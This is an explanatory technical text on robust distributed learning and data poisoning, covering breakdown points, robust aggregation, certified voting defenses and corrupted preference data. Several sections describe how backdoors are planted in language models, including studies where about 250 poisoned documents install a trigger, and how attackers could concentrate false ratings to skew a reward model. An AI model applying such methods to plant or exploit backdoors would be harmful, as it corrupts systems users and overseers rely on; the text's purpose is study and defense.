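A model can fit its training data well and still do badly on new examples. Its generalisation error is its loss on new examples minus its loss on the training data. In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2026) asked whether dishonest contributors increase this error more by sending arbitrary gradients or by poisoning their data. A contributor who poisons their data must choose a false dataset before training begins and then compute gradients from it correctly.

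The error floor on the training data has the same order for both kinds of attack. The example that proved the floor unavoidable needed only false values of aᵢ, with every contributor computing its gradient correctly. Boudou and colleagues found that generalisation does differ between the two.

The analysis measures how much the model's loss on any one input can change if a single honest training example changes. This sensitivity is an upper limit on the average generalisation error. With n contributors, f of them dishonest, the server chooses the set of n − f gradients whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and averages them. For convex losses, where any local minimum is also a global minimum, poisoned data add a term of order f/(n − f) to the sensitivity. Arbitrary gradients add a term of at least order √(f/(n − 2f)) when a third or more of the contributors are dishonest. Both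 terms grow with the number of training rounds.

When dishonest contributors can only poison their data, changing one honest example can at worst make the server replace f of the gradients it averages with others, and each of these gradients has a limited length. Contributors who can send anything and see every report can respond to the changed example by changing everything they send.

Up to a constant factor, arbitrary gradients can cause at least

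(n − f) / √(f(n − 2f))

times as much generalisation error as the worst poisoned data. This ratio is 2 when a third of the contributors are dishonest, and 7.2 with 50 dishonest contributors out of 101. The rates from Yin and colleagues show no such gap, but they assume that all honest data come from the same source, whereas Boudou and colleagues allow different sources.

Boudou and colleagues checked their result on a one-parameter problem with 15 contributors, of whom one to seven were dishonest. Arbitrary gradients caused much more generalisation error at every number of dishonest contributors they tested. With fewer than five, the proof does not show whether the gap is more than a constant factor. They designed the problem to bring out the worst case, so the gap may not be typical of real training.

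One practical response is to make contributors prove that they computed their gradients from a dataset fixed in advance. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let them do this without revealing the data. The proofs would stop contributors from sending arbitrary gradients but not from using poisoned data, so the server would still need a robust aggregation rule.

### Rare inputs

The convergence theorem limits the gradient of an average loss, and bad behaviour on rare inputs hardly affects an average. If a model's loss is 10 too high on one input in 10,000, the average loss rises by only 0.001. Even if the gradient on those inputs has a length of 100, they add at most 0.01 to the length of the average gradient. The square of that is 0.0001, compared with the floor of 0.84 in the earlier example. If no honest contributor holds such inputs, the honest contributors' average loss and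 its gradient do not change.

A model can therefore satisfy the theorem and still contain a backdoor, which is harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When a change to the model harms ordinary inputs, the honest gradients counteract it, which is why the drift described above eventually stops. They do not counteract a change that affects only inputs missing from the honest data, so small errors in that direction can keep accumulating even if the server's error stays within its bound in every round.

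*Learning from History* treats backdoors as a separate problem from the attacks in its theorems, and notes that differences between honest contributors make this problem especially hard. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until the trigger appears, so measuring its accuracy on ordinary data would not reveal the backdoor. The same gap between average and rare behaviour matters when a few poisoned documents enter a language model's training text.

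## How far do differences among honest contributors lower the limit?

The convergence theorem assumes that the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds a fixed number G², whatever the model's parameters are. This is often false when contributors hold different kinds of data. *Robust Distributed Learning* replaced the assumption with a weaker one and proved that the breakdown point then falls below one half, in some cases far below.

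### Why unusual data can look like an attack

For a model that sorts examples into classes, Erbani, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2025), in *A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity*, write a contributor's gradient as a weighted average:

gradient ≈ Σ (share of the contributor's examples in class c) · (average gradient on class c)

where the sum runs over the classes. The approximation is good if the contributor has enough examples of each class that it holds. Contributors with different mixes of classes therefore send different gradients, even if every label is correct. When Erbani and colleagues trained a small network to tell three species of iris apart, the gradients for the three species pointed in very different directions.

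Suppose a model has one parameter, and its average gradient is 1 on scans of a common disease and −4 on scans of a rare one. At nine hospitals, 90% of the scans show the common disease, so each hospital sends 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. A specialist hospital with the opposite mix sends 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5. If a saboteur took the specialist's place and sent −3.5, the server would receive the same ten numbers, so any rule that limits the saboteur's influence limits the specialist's just as much.

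### Disagreement without a fixed limit

*Robust Distributed Learning* uses two data points to show why assuming a fixed bound G² is too strict. In least-squares regression with one parameter w, a data point has an input x and a target y, and its loss is ½(wx − y)². One honest contributor holds the point x = 1, y = 0, and the other holds x = 0, y = 1. Their gradients are w and 0, so the average is w/2 and the variance is w²/4. At w = 10 the variance is 25, and at w = 1,000 it is 250,000. No fixed G² bounds the variance for every w, so the convergence theorem does not cover even this simple problem.

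The weaker assumption lets the disagreement grow with the honest average gradient, g. Honest contributors satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for all values of the parameters,

variance of the honest gradients ≤ G² + B² · ‖g‖²

G² limits the disagreement where the honest average gradient is zero, and B sets how fast the disagreement may grow as that gradient grows. Setting B = 0 recovers the old assumption. In the two-point example, ‖g‖² is also w²/4, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B = 1.

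For convex losses, the paper also shows that B² = 2L/μ − 1 always works, where L is the largest curvature of any honest contributor's loss and μ is the smallest curvature of their average loss. This value can be larger than necessary. In the two-point example, L is 1 and μ is ½, so the formula gives B² = 3, although B² = 1 is enough.

### The lower breakdown point

The main theorem concerns bowl-shaped average losses with a curvature of at least μ. If G is above zero, no algorithm can guarantee a finite error on every problem that satisfies the condition unless

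f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below that share, no algorithm can guarantee to bring the average honest loss closer to its minimum than

1/(8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The corresponding limit for ‖g‖² is ¼ · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G². When B = 0, the breakdown point is again one half, and the error limit is the same as in the previous section.

The condition on f/n is the same as B²f < n − 2f. The honest contributors must therefore outnumber the dishonest ones by more than B² times the number of dishonest ones. The table shows the effect for 100 contributors and B² = 2:

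| Dishonest contributors (f) | Honest lead (n − 2f) | Lead required (more than 2f) | Factor f/(n − 4f) | Factor if B = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 20 | 0.17 | 0.125 |
| 20 | 60 | 40 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 24 | 52 | 48 | 6 | 0.46 |
| 25 | 50 | 50 | no bound | 0.5 |

With 25 dishonest contributors, three-quarters of the group is honest and the guarantee is still gone.

### The proof

Like the proof for one half, this one uses two explanations that the server cannot tell apart. For a model with one parameter w, it divides the contributors into three groups:

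- f contributors have the loss (α/2)(w − z)², which is lowest at w = z.
- Another f have the loss (α/2)w², which is lowest at w = 0.
- The other n − 2f have the loss w²/(2K), which is also lowest at 0 but is almost flat when K is large.

Either of the first two groups could be the dishonest one. If the group at z is lying, the best parameter for the honest contributors is 0. If the group at 0 is lying, the best parameter lies between 0 and z and approaches z as K grows.

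The threshold is easiest to see if the third group's loss is completely flat. Take 100 contributors, 25 of them dishonest, and α = 1. Suppose the honest ones are the 25 at z and the 50 with a flat loss. Their gradients are w − z for 25 of them and 0 for the rest, so

average gradient = (w − z)/3

variance = 2(w − z)²/9

The variance is exactly twice the square of the average, so the condition holds with B² = 2 for every z. The same is true if the honest group at 0 replaces the one at z. The server cannot distinguish these two cases, because in both of them 25 contributors appear to have data favouring z, 25 appear to have data favouring 0, and 50 have data favouring neither. Any answer is therefore at least z/2 from the truth in one of the cases, and the error can be arbitrarily large because z can be.

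The published proof keeps a slight curvature of 1/K in the third group and makes z² grow in proportion to K. The unavoidable error then also grows in proportion to K, which can be arbitrarily large.

The flat case, in which only k of the h honest contributors have data that bear on some parameter and those k agree, shows where the formula comes from. The variance is then (h − k)/k times the square of the average, so B² is (h − k)/k, and the theorem's condition reduces to f < k. The condition therefore fails once the dishonest contributors are as numerous as the honest ones with relevant data, because the other honest contributors cannot help outvote them.

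Below the threshold, a flat third group would make the honest gradients differ by more than the condition allows, so K has to stay finite. With 20 dishonest contributors out of 100, B² = 2 and G = μ = 1, the proof uses these losses:

- 1.5(w − 4/3)² for 20 contributors
- 1.5w² for another 20
- w²/6 for the other 60

If the 20 at 4/3 are honest, the average honest gradient is w − 1, so the best parameter is 1. The variance of the honest gradients is then 4w²/3 − 4w + 3, which never exceeds the 1 + 2(w − 1)² = 2w² − 4w + 3 that the condition allows. If those 20 are lying, the best parameter is 0. Any w the server chooses is at least ½ from one of these two best parameters. In the corresponding case, the loss is at least 1/8 above its minimum and ‖g‖² is at least ¼, which are exactly the theorem's limits when the factor is 1.

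### The experiment with one digit each

*Robust Distributed Learning* compared the theorem with training on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. Each of ten honest contributors held images of a single digit, and between one and nine dishonest contributors sent reversed gradients. The model was logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained for 500 rounds. The server applied nearest-neighbour mixing and then the trimmed mean, Krum, the coordinate-wise median or the geometric median. All four combinations failed to converge once the dishonest share passed a quarter, which first happened with four dishonest contributors out of 14 (29%).

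A breakdown point of a quarter corresponds to B² = 2, but the experiment does not establish that value. B is hard to measure because the condition covers all parameters. The paper estimated it by checking 101 points on a straight line between the best parameters and a very distant point, then choosing the G and B that gave the smallest error bound. The search considered only values of B² up to (n − 2f)/f, where the bound becomes infinite, so it could not have predicted a breakdown. The paper used it only to compare error bounds. The theorem explains how training can fail well below one half, but it was not used to predict a quarter for these data. The failure of four rules against one attack also does not prove that every other method would fail.

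The share of dishonest contributors at which training fails also depends on the task. In a least-squares problem where each of seven honest contributors held a single data point, the trimmed mean with mixing still converged with three dishonest contributors out of ten, under four different attacks. In a larger version with 20 honest contributors, the theoretical upper bound followed the general shape of the measured error. But once more than a quarter of contributors were dishonest, the bound exceeded the loss at the start of training, so it no longer guaranteed that training would reduce the loss.

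### The gap between the limit and the known rules

The theorem shows what no method can do. To see what existing rules achieve, put the new condition into the convergence proof. The server's squared error in a round is now at most κG² + κB²‖g‖², and the proof needs this to be smaller than ‖g‖². If κB² is 1 or more, the bound on the error is at least as large as the gradient itself, however large the gradient is. If κB² is below 1, the error floor is

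κG² / (1 − κB²)

If a rule attained the smallest possible κ, f/(n − 2f), the requirement κB² < 1 would be equivalent to f/n < 1/(2 + B²), and the upper and lower limits would meet. *Robust Distributed Learning* identifies no such rule.

With 100 contributors and B² = 2, κ must be below ½. The trimmed mean's proven coefficient is small enough for up to six dishonest contributors, whereas the impossibility result would allow up to 24. For MultiKrum with m = n − f, *Byzantine Machine Learning* gives a lower bound on κ that prevents this convergence proof from covering more than nine, however tight the analysis. Mixing brings several rules to within a constant factor of the smallest possible κ, but that constant still lowers the breakdown point. The earlier formula for mixing followed by the trimmed mean covers only four dishonest contributors here.

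Training may also slow down. The convergence bound requires 1/(1 − κB²) times as many rounds as when B is zero, or about eight times as many for the trimmed mean with six dishonest contributors. Whether some slowdown is unavoidable is an open question.

### Honest contributors who lose their influence

A server can satisfy the guarantee and still ignore honest contributors. Chen and colleagues' argument with zeros and ones implies that if a server is designed to tolerate 10 dishonest contributors out of 100, the only ten hospitals that treat a rare disease could have no influence on a parameter on which the other 90 agree. This follows from the guarantee itself, so a better rule with the same guarantee would not avoid it.

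Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, measured which institutions lose influence in practice. The study used three medical datasets, divided as the institutions really hold them: heart disease across four hospitals, breast cancer across six regions, and skin lesions across six clinics. Every contributor was honest, but the server was set up to tolerate one dishonest contributor. The table compares the coordinate-wise median with the plain average, giving each institution equal weight. Influence is measured relative to an equal share, so 1 means no loss of influence. The scores are accuracy for heart disease, how well the model ranks patients' survival for breast cancer, and accuracy averaged over lesion types for skin lesions.

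| Dataset | Institution the median discounted most | Its share of the training data | Its influence | Score with the average | Score with the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | Switzerland | 6.2% | 0.49 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| Breast cancer | South (US) | 18.0% | 0.64 | 82.0 | 79.2 |
| Skin lesions | Centre 0 | 53.4% | 0.48 | 49.6 | 44.3 |

The median gave less weight to the smallest hospital in the first dataset and the largest clinic in the third. An institution generally had less influence the further its updates were from the consensus, whatever its size. The median raised the overall score for heart disease but lowered it by about five points for skin lesions. Krum, which never selected the largest clinic's update, scored only 23.2 on skin lesions.

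Weighting institutions by their amount of data shifted the problem to other institutions. The largest skin clinic holds more than half the images, so a weighted median returned that clinic's update. Accuracy on the second-largest clinic's patients was 43.1%, compared with 74.3% under a weighted average. Malkani also left institutions out of training, which lowered accuracy on their own patients by as much as 34.4 points for heart disease and 42 for skin lesions. These figures come from a small number of institutions and simple linear models, so they may not carry over to larger systems.

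Correcting for differences among honest contributors by giving extra weight to those whose data the model fits poorly can also increase the influence of bad data. *FedPCA* (2025) found that contributors with rare data and contributors with wrong labels both have a higher loss than the others, and that their losses follow a similar course during training. A fairness method that favoured high-loss contributors raised the weight of both groups, and adding a robust method lowered it for both.

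### Making honest gradients more alike

Erbani and colleagues try to prevent honest contributors' gradients from differing. The server announces a target mix of classes, and each contributor reweights its examples to match that mix before computing a gradient. If the target is half of each class, a contributor with 90% common and 10% rare cases multiplies the loss on each common case by 5/9 and on each rare case by 5. Its gradient is then close to what a balanced dataset would give, and so are the other honest gradients. An ordinary robust rule can then combine the gradients, provided fewer than half of the contributors are dishonest.

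The alignment follows from the formula for the gradient, and Erbani and colleagues support the design with further proofs, but the evidence that the method beats bucketing and mixing is experimental. The method assumes that contributors differ only in their mix of classes. If two hospitals use different scanners, scans of the same disease can produce different gradients, and reweighting does not correct that. A contributor also cannot reweight examples it does not have, so the method could not align the honest contributors in the experiment where each had only one digit.

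*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses systems that enlarge updates from contributors with a high loss. A large update may then come from an attacker or from an honest contributor whom the model serves badly. The server computes a reference gradient for each class from 20 verified examples that it holds. It rejects updates that are implausibly large or that do not resemble any mixture of the reference gradients. Sun and colleagues proved that honest updates are, on average, such mixtures if contributors differ only in their mix of classes.

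The evidence for the method's accuracy under attack is experimental. With ten honest and four dishonest contributors per round, the method rejected at most 9.7% of the high-loss honest updates. On a standard set of small photographs, its accuracy under the worst of seven attacks was 73.9%, compared with 43.8% for the next-best method. Without an attack, it was up to 2.6 percentage points less accurate than the best alternative.

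### Learning the weights, or separate models

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025) have the server learn how much each contributor should count. It chooses the model's parameters and the weights λᵢ together to minimise

Σ λᵢ · (loss of contributor i)

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. The server limits how many contributors can have nonzero weight and how large any one weight can be. In each round, it sends out a trial version of the model, collects each contributor's loss and gradient, and adjusts the weights before making the real update. With the tightest limits, it drops f contributors and weights the others equally. Looser limits let it give more weight to contributors whose data would otherwise have too little effect.

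Parsa and colleagues prove, under stated assumptions, that the method withstands dishonest contributors and that training converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum. They also report better accuracy than existing methods in experiments, including one on handwritten digits with 200 contributors, 40% of them dishonest. However, the lower breakdown point rules out a general guarantee at 40% unless B² is below ½. The method may also fail to protect honest minorities, because minimising the weighted loss favours contributors whose loss is already low, and an honest contributor with rare data may have a high loss.

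*ProDiGy* (2025) scores contributors partly by how close their updates are to one another. It reports a significant improvement in experiments where contributors' data differ greatly.

Another approach is to stop requiring one model for everyone. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning*, Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026) have contributors use a robust rule to train most of the network jointly, but each contributor keeps its own final layer. Two hospitals can then share the part that extracts features from a scan and draw different conclusions from those features. Toso and colleagues prove an error bound with no permanent term for differences between contributors' models, and the remaining terms shrink with more training rounds or more data per contributor. This result does not contradict the lower breakdown point, which applies to a single model that must minimise the average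 honest loss.

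## Does the guarantee cover people who supply data or ratings?

An honest majority protects a model from false data or ratings only if the training method makes use of that majority, and ordinary training does not. A developer usually pools everyone's examples and minimises the average loss over the pool. If contributor i supplies Nᵢ examples with an average gradient gᵢ, the gradient of the pooled loss is

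(N₁g₁ + N₂g₂ + … + Nₙgₙ) / (N₁ + N₂ + … + Nₙ)

This average is weighted by the number of examples each person supplies. If 99 people supply 100 examples each and one person supplies 9,900, that person controls half the pool.

If a model predicts a number, a single example with an extreme false target can still shift this average as far as an attacker likes. This is harder with a classifier, because a false label has to be one of the existing classes.

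The developer could compute a separate gradient for each person's data and combine the gradients with a robust rule. The earlier theorems would then apply, but they do not rule out backdoors.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that the number of poisoned documents in a language model's training text matters much more than the share of the text that the attacker controls. Researchers used to describe these attacks by that share. The study was a joint project of the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

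They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double the amount of clean text. They ran each combination three times, training 72 models in total.

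The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but did not work reliably at any size with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text.

The pattern was similar in fine-tuning, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Raising the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

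A simplified calculation gives a possible reason why clean data offer so little protection. If training passes through the data once in batches of a fixed size, each poisoned document contributes to one update, and the size of its contribution does not depend on the number of clean documents. Clean documents without the trigger do little to reverse that contribution, so the total push towards the backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. Larger models can also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution.

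The result also fits the earlier finding that honest contributors help protect a parameter only if their data provide information about it. If no honest contributor's data contain the trigger, even an overwhelming honest majority doesn't help.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, exactly solved a model of the problem with a single artificial neuron, in which the attacker adds a trigger of adjustable strength to some examples and changes their labels. The required trigger strength grows as 1/√(poisoned share) if the neuron cannot adapt the features it responds to, but only as the fourth root of 1/(poisoned share) if it can. If the number of poisoned examples stays fixed while the dataset grows 20-fold, the trigger must be 4.5 times as strong without feature learning, but only 2.1 times as strong with it. This explains why dilution is a weak defence,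 but not why the required number of poisoned examples would stay constant for an unchanged trigger.

Damage to a model's overall quality does depend on the poisoned share. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse language models predicted clean text after training on partly corrupted text. The damage grew roughly as a power of the share. They proved that the power would generally be 2 if the loss were smooth and training reached a well-defined minimum, so cutting the share to a hundredth would cut the damage to a ten-thousandth. The powers they measured were not whole numbers and changed with model size and training time.

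Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern found in the 2025 study holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

Later studies found opposite effects of model size on how well poisoning survives clean training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that a backdoor from poisoning 0.1% of the pretraining data survived clean later training, and did so more often in larger models. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, tested false text that favoured one company over a competitor. After clean fine-tuning, a model with 65 million parameters kept about 40%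 of the bias, while models with 709 million and 1.3 billion kept less than 15%. The results may differ because a bias between companies appears in answers to ordinary questions, which clean training can change more easily than a response to a trigger.

Robust aggregation of individual documents' gradients would not easily solve the problem, because a language model is supposed to learn some facts that appear in only a few hundred documents. A rule strict enough to filter out any pattern found in 250 documents would also filter out those facts, since it cannot distinguish them from planted falsehoods.

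### Models that vote

A developer can limit the influence of each example by training many models on separate data. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proved a guarantee for the following procedure:

1. Divide the training data into k parts with a fixed formula that looks only at the content of each example.
2. Train one model on each part, using a procedure that always gives the same model for the same data.
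3. Let the models vote on each new input, and return the answer with the most votes.

The formula is applied to each example separately, so adding or removing an example changes only one part and therefore at most one vote.

Suppose 1,000 models vote 620 to 380 for "cat" over "dog". Each bad example can turn at most one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 119 bad examples the vote is still at least 501 to 499. With 120 it could be a tie, so the prediction is safe against at least 119 bad examples, or 120 if ties go to "cat". In general, the number of tolerated changes is

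⌊(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if a tie would go to the runner-up and 0 otherwise.

The calculation counts additions and removals. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one part and may add the altered version to another. The same vote therefore tolerates only 59 altered examples.

The developer does not need clean data to use the certificate. If the pool already contains up to 119 added false examples, a vote of 620 to 380 shows that the prediction would have been the same without them. The proof does not depend on how similar honest examples are or how many parameters the models have. It also covers inputs that contain a trigger, provided the developer counts the votes on that exact input. The prediction may still be wrong, because the certificate shows only that bad data did not change it.

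The method loses accuracy because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi tested it on 60,000 handwritten digits and 50,000 small photographs. The last column gives the number of additions or removals at which half the test images still had a correct and certified answer.

| Data | Models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Tolerated changes |
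|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Photographs | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

Using more models raises the highest possible certificate, which is about k/2 for k models, but leaves each model with less data. For the photographs, the loss of accuracy outweighed the benefit of extra votes. Even a unanimous vote of 1,000 models tolerates at most 500 bad examples, which is 1% of 50,000. The certificate therefore requires far more than a majority of the examples to be honest.

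Levine and Feizi found a much better trade-off when an attacker can change only labels. Each model can then learn visual features from all the photographs, without labels, and use labels only from its own part of the data. With 1,000 models, the vote was 89.0% accurate and tolerated 392 false labels.

These certificates are based on the number of false examples, so they give little protection against a person who supplies thousands of them. One contributor with 1,000 false examples could have some in almost every part. If the developer instead assigned all of a person's data to the same part, each dishonest contributor would control at most one vote. This works only if the developer can tell which examples come from the same person.

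### Stronger certificates

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a learner needs m clean examples to answer accurately, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most on the order of N/m false ones. Voting reaches that order because N examples are enough to train N/m accurate models. If the conjecture is true, no method can beat voting with the most data-efficient learner by more than a constant factor.

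A developer can still prove a stronger guarantee for a particular set of models. Levine and Feizi's proof assumes that one bad example is always enough to change a model's vote, which is often far too pessimistic. In *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026) calculate how many false labels each model can withstand, then find the fewest false labels an attacker would need to change the result. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2, and changing any one model's vote takes 40 false labels. If ties go to the runner-up, the attacker needs 120 false labels to change three votes, so the prediction tolerates 119. Levine and Feizi's proof would guarantee that it tolerates only two.

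On the set of small photographs, ten models with this extra information tolerated up to 26.5% more false labels in the median case than 1,000 models without it. The exact calculation applies to idealised, infinitely wide neural networks and to attacks that change only the labels.

Language models need a different certificate because many answers can be acceptable. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) calculate how many changes an attacker must make to produce a specific harmful output. Suppose ten models split their votes for the next word 4, 3 and 3, and none votes for the harmful word. One changed vote can alter the winner, but the harmful word needs three votes to tie and four to win outright.

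They tested this on a model that chooses which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 examples into 500 parts and fine-tuned a separate copy of a 1-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or about 0.5% of the data, to produce a different valid call. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without fine-tuning. Running all 500 copies one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Running them in parallel on more hardware would remove the delay but not the extra computation.

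The certificate covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so a backdoor in that model could affect every vote. Training each copy from scratch on its own part of the text would avoid this, but would leave each with a small fraction of the data a language model normally needs.

### When the plain average does better

Robust rules are designed for contributors who can send anything. If contributors can falsify only labels, the plain average may be safer. Peng, Li and Ling (2024), in *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust Than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks*, proved this for cases where honest contributors' data differ strongly.

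In their setting, dishonest contributors have false labels but compute their gradients correctly. Let A be the greatest distance between a dishonest contributor's gradient and the honest average, and let ξ be the greatest such distance for an honest contributor. The error of the plain average is

average of all gradients − honest average = δ · (dishonest average − honest average)

so its length is at most δA. A robust rule has an error of at most ρξ, where ρ plays a similar role to the robustness coefficient but measures disagreement by the most distant honest gradient. No rule can guarantee a ρ below δ/(1 − 2δ), or below 1 if that is smaller.

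The comparison depends on the sizes of A and ξ. Peng and colleagues showed that, for a simple classifier, false labels can move a gradient only a limited distance, which depends on the inputs and the number of classes. If each honest contributor holds a different class, honest gradients can be about that far from their average too. A is then similar to ξ, which means false labels are no more extreme than unusual honest data. Ignoring constants, the squared error is then bounded by δ²ξ² for the plain average and δ²ξ²/(1 − 2δ)² for the trimmed mean. When 40% of contributors are dishonest, the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times as large.

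Suppose every gradient must lie between −1 and 1. Of nine honest contributors, six report 1 and three report −1, so the honest average is 0.33. A tenth contributor is dishonest and may report anything in the range. The worst lie moves the plain average to 0.2, an error of 0.13. For the trimmed mean, the worst lie is 1, which gives 0.5, an error of 0.17. The median is 1 for any lie, an error of 0.67.

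The advantage reverses when honest contributors hold similar data. If ξ is a tenth of A and the dishonest share is 10%, the bound on the squared error is about 64 times smaller for the trimmed mean than for the plain average. This explains why the average did badly in Yin and colleagues' earlier experiment with false digit labels, where the machines held similar data.

Peng and colleagues tested methods on handwritten digits and small photographs, with ten contributors, one of whom had false labels. When each contributor held a single class, the plain average was the most accurate method, although every method was less accurate than training without an attack. When all contributors held similar data, most methods did well. In the intermediate case, some robust rules beat the average when a simple classifier was trained on digits.

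The bound for the plain average holds even when most contributors have false labels. This is consistent with the limit of one half, which assumes an unlimited range of possible reports. With a dishonest majority, the bound may be too large to be useful, and it no longer holds if contributors can invent inputs of any size or send gradients that they did not compute from data. Boudou and colleagues showed that arbitrary gradients can harm generalisation more than poisoned data can.

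### Majority voting among annotators

People who label data or rate a model's answers can also vote. But honest annotators can make mistakes, so the majority answer can be wrong even when most annotators are honest. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each honest annotator is right with probability p, independently of the others, and dishonest annotators all give the wrong answer. The table shows how often a majority of five annotators is right, and the share of dishonest annotators that a very large group can tolerate.

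| Accuracy of an honest annotator (p) | No dishonest annotators | One of five | Two of five | Limit for a large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 95% | 73% | 44% |
| 80% | 94% | 82% | 51% | 37.5% |
| 60% | 68% | 48% | 22% | 17% |

With two dishonest annotators out of five, all three honest ones have to be right. At 80% accuracy this happens with probability 0.8³, or 51%, which is hardly better than a coin toss. In a large group, a share of about (1 − δ)p gives the correct answer, and this must exceed one half. The condition is therefore

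δ < 1 − 1/(2p)

The limit is one half only if honest annotators never make mistakes, and zero if they guess.

Below the limit, more annotators make the vote more reliable. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the probability of a wrong majority among n annotators is at most

exp(−2(1 − δ)n · (p − 1/(2(1 − δ)))²)

With 100 annotators, 20 of them dishonest, and an accuracy of 80%, this is 0.7%.

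Independence matters as much as accuracy. Suppose a misleading feature fools every annotator on 10% of the questions, and each is right 89% of the time on the rest. Each annotator is then about 80% accurate overall, as in the middle row of the table. But no number of annotators can raise the majority's accuracy above 90%, because they all make the same mistake on the misleading questions. Annotators who copy from one another or use the same AI tool may also share mistakes in this way without intending to deceive.

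Majority voting also assumes there is a correct answer. If 60% of honest people prefer short replies and 40% prefer long ones, the vote records only the preference for short replies, even though nobody in the minority has made an error. If most annotators are dishonest, the developer needs outside information, such as a few verified labels, to tell which group to trust.

### Learning from corrupted comparisons

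Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train a reward model to predict those choices. The reward model's scores guide the training of the language model. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, if answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, a person prefers A with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

so the difference in rewards is log(p/(1 − p)).

Suppose a share δ of the comparisons between A and B is dishonest, and there are enough comparisons to make chance errors negligible. If honest people prefer A with probability p, the observed share for A can be anything from (1 − δ)p to (1 − δ)p + δ. For p = 60%, the true reward difference is 0.41, and dishonest comparisons have this effect:

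| Dishonest share of comparisons | Observed share for A | Estimated reward difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 54% to 64% | 0.16 to 0.58 |
| 20% | 48% to 68% | −0.08 to 0.75 |

Attackers can reverse the ranking even when 80% of comparisons are honest. If a fraction δ of comparisons are dishonest, a majority vote is certain to pick the answer that honest people prefer only when more than 1/(2(1 − δ)) of the honest comparisons favor it. That threshold is 55.6% when δ is 10%.

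No method that uses only these comparisons can do better, because the same data can arise when the correct ranking is different. If 10% of the comparisons are dishonest, the observed vote can be exactly even because honest people prefer A 55.6% of the time and all the dishonest comparisons favour B, or because the same is true with A and B swapped.

The error in the reward itself can be much larger when preferences are strong. If honest people almost always prefer A, the true reward difference can be arbitrarily large, yet a 10% dishonest share can hold the estimate at 2.2 or less. The error of this estimate is therefore bounded only if the true reward differences are bounded.

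A bound on the reward model's error also limits how much worse than the best answer the choice of a language model, or policy, that uses it can be. If every estimated reward is within ε of its true value, the answer with the highest estimated reward has a true reward at most 2ε below the best answer's, because the estimate may be ε too high for the chosen answer and ε too low for the best. The bound has to hold for every answer the policy could give, including unusual ones that nobody has rated.

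These calculations assume that the dishonest share is the same for every pair. An attacker who controls 1% of a dataset could put all the false comparisons on one topic and supply most of the ratings for it. The reward model may then be wrong about that topic even though 99% of all ratings are honest. Many datasets also contain only one comparison per pair, so honest ratings can outweigh a false one only when the model generalises from similar pairs.

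Partition-and-vote certificates avoid the assumption about each pair by counting changes across the whole dataset. Ghitu and Wicker divided a public set of human preferences into 20 parts and trained a copy of a language model on each, repeating this for three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The basic certificate guaranteed that up to nine changes to the preference data would not alter the first token of the answer for 46%, 10% and 23% of test prompts on the three models. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised these figures to 62%, 42% and 54%. With only 20 copies voting, the certificate cannot cover many more than nine changes, however large the dataset is.

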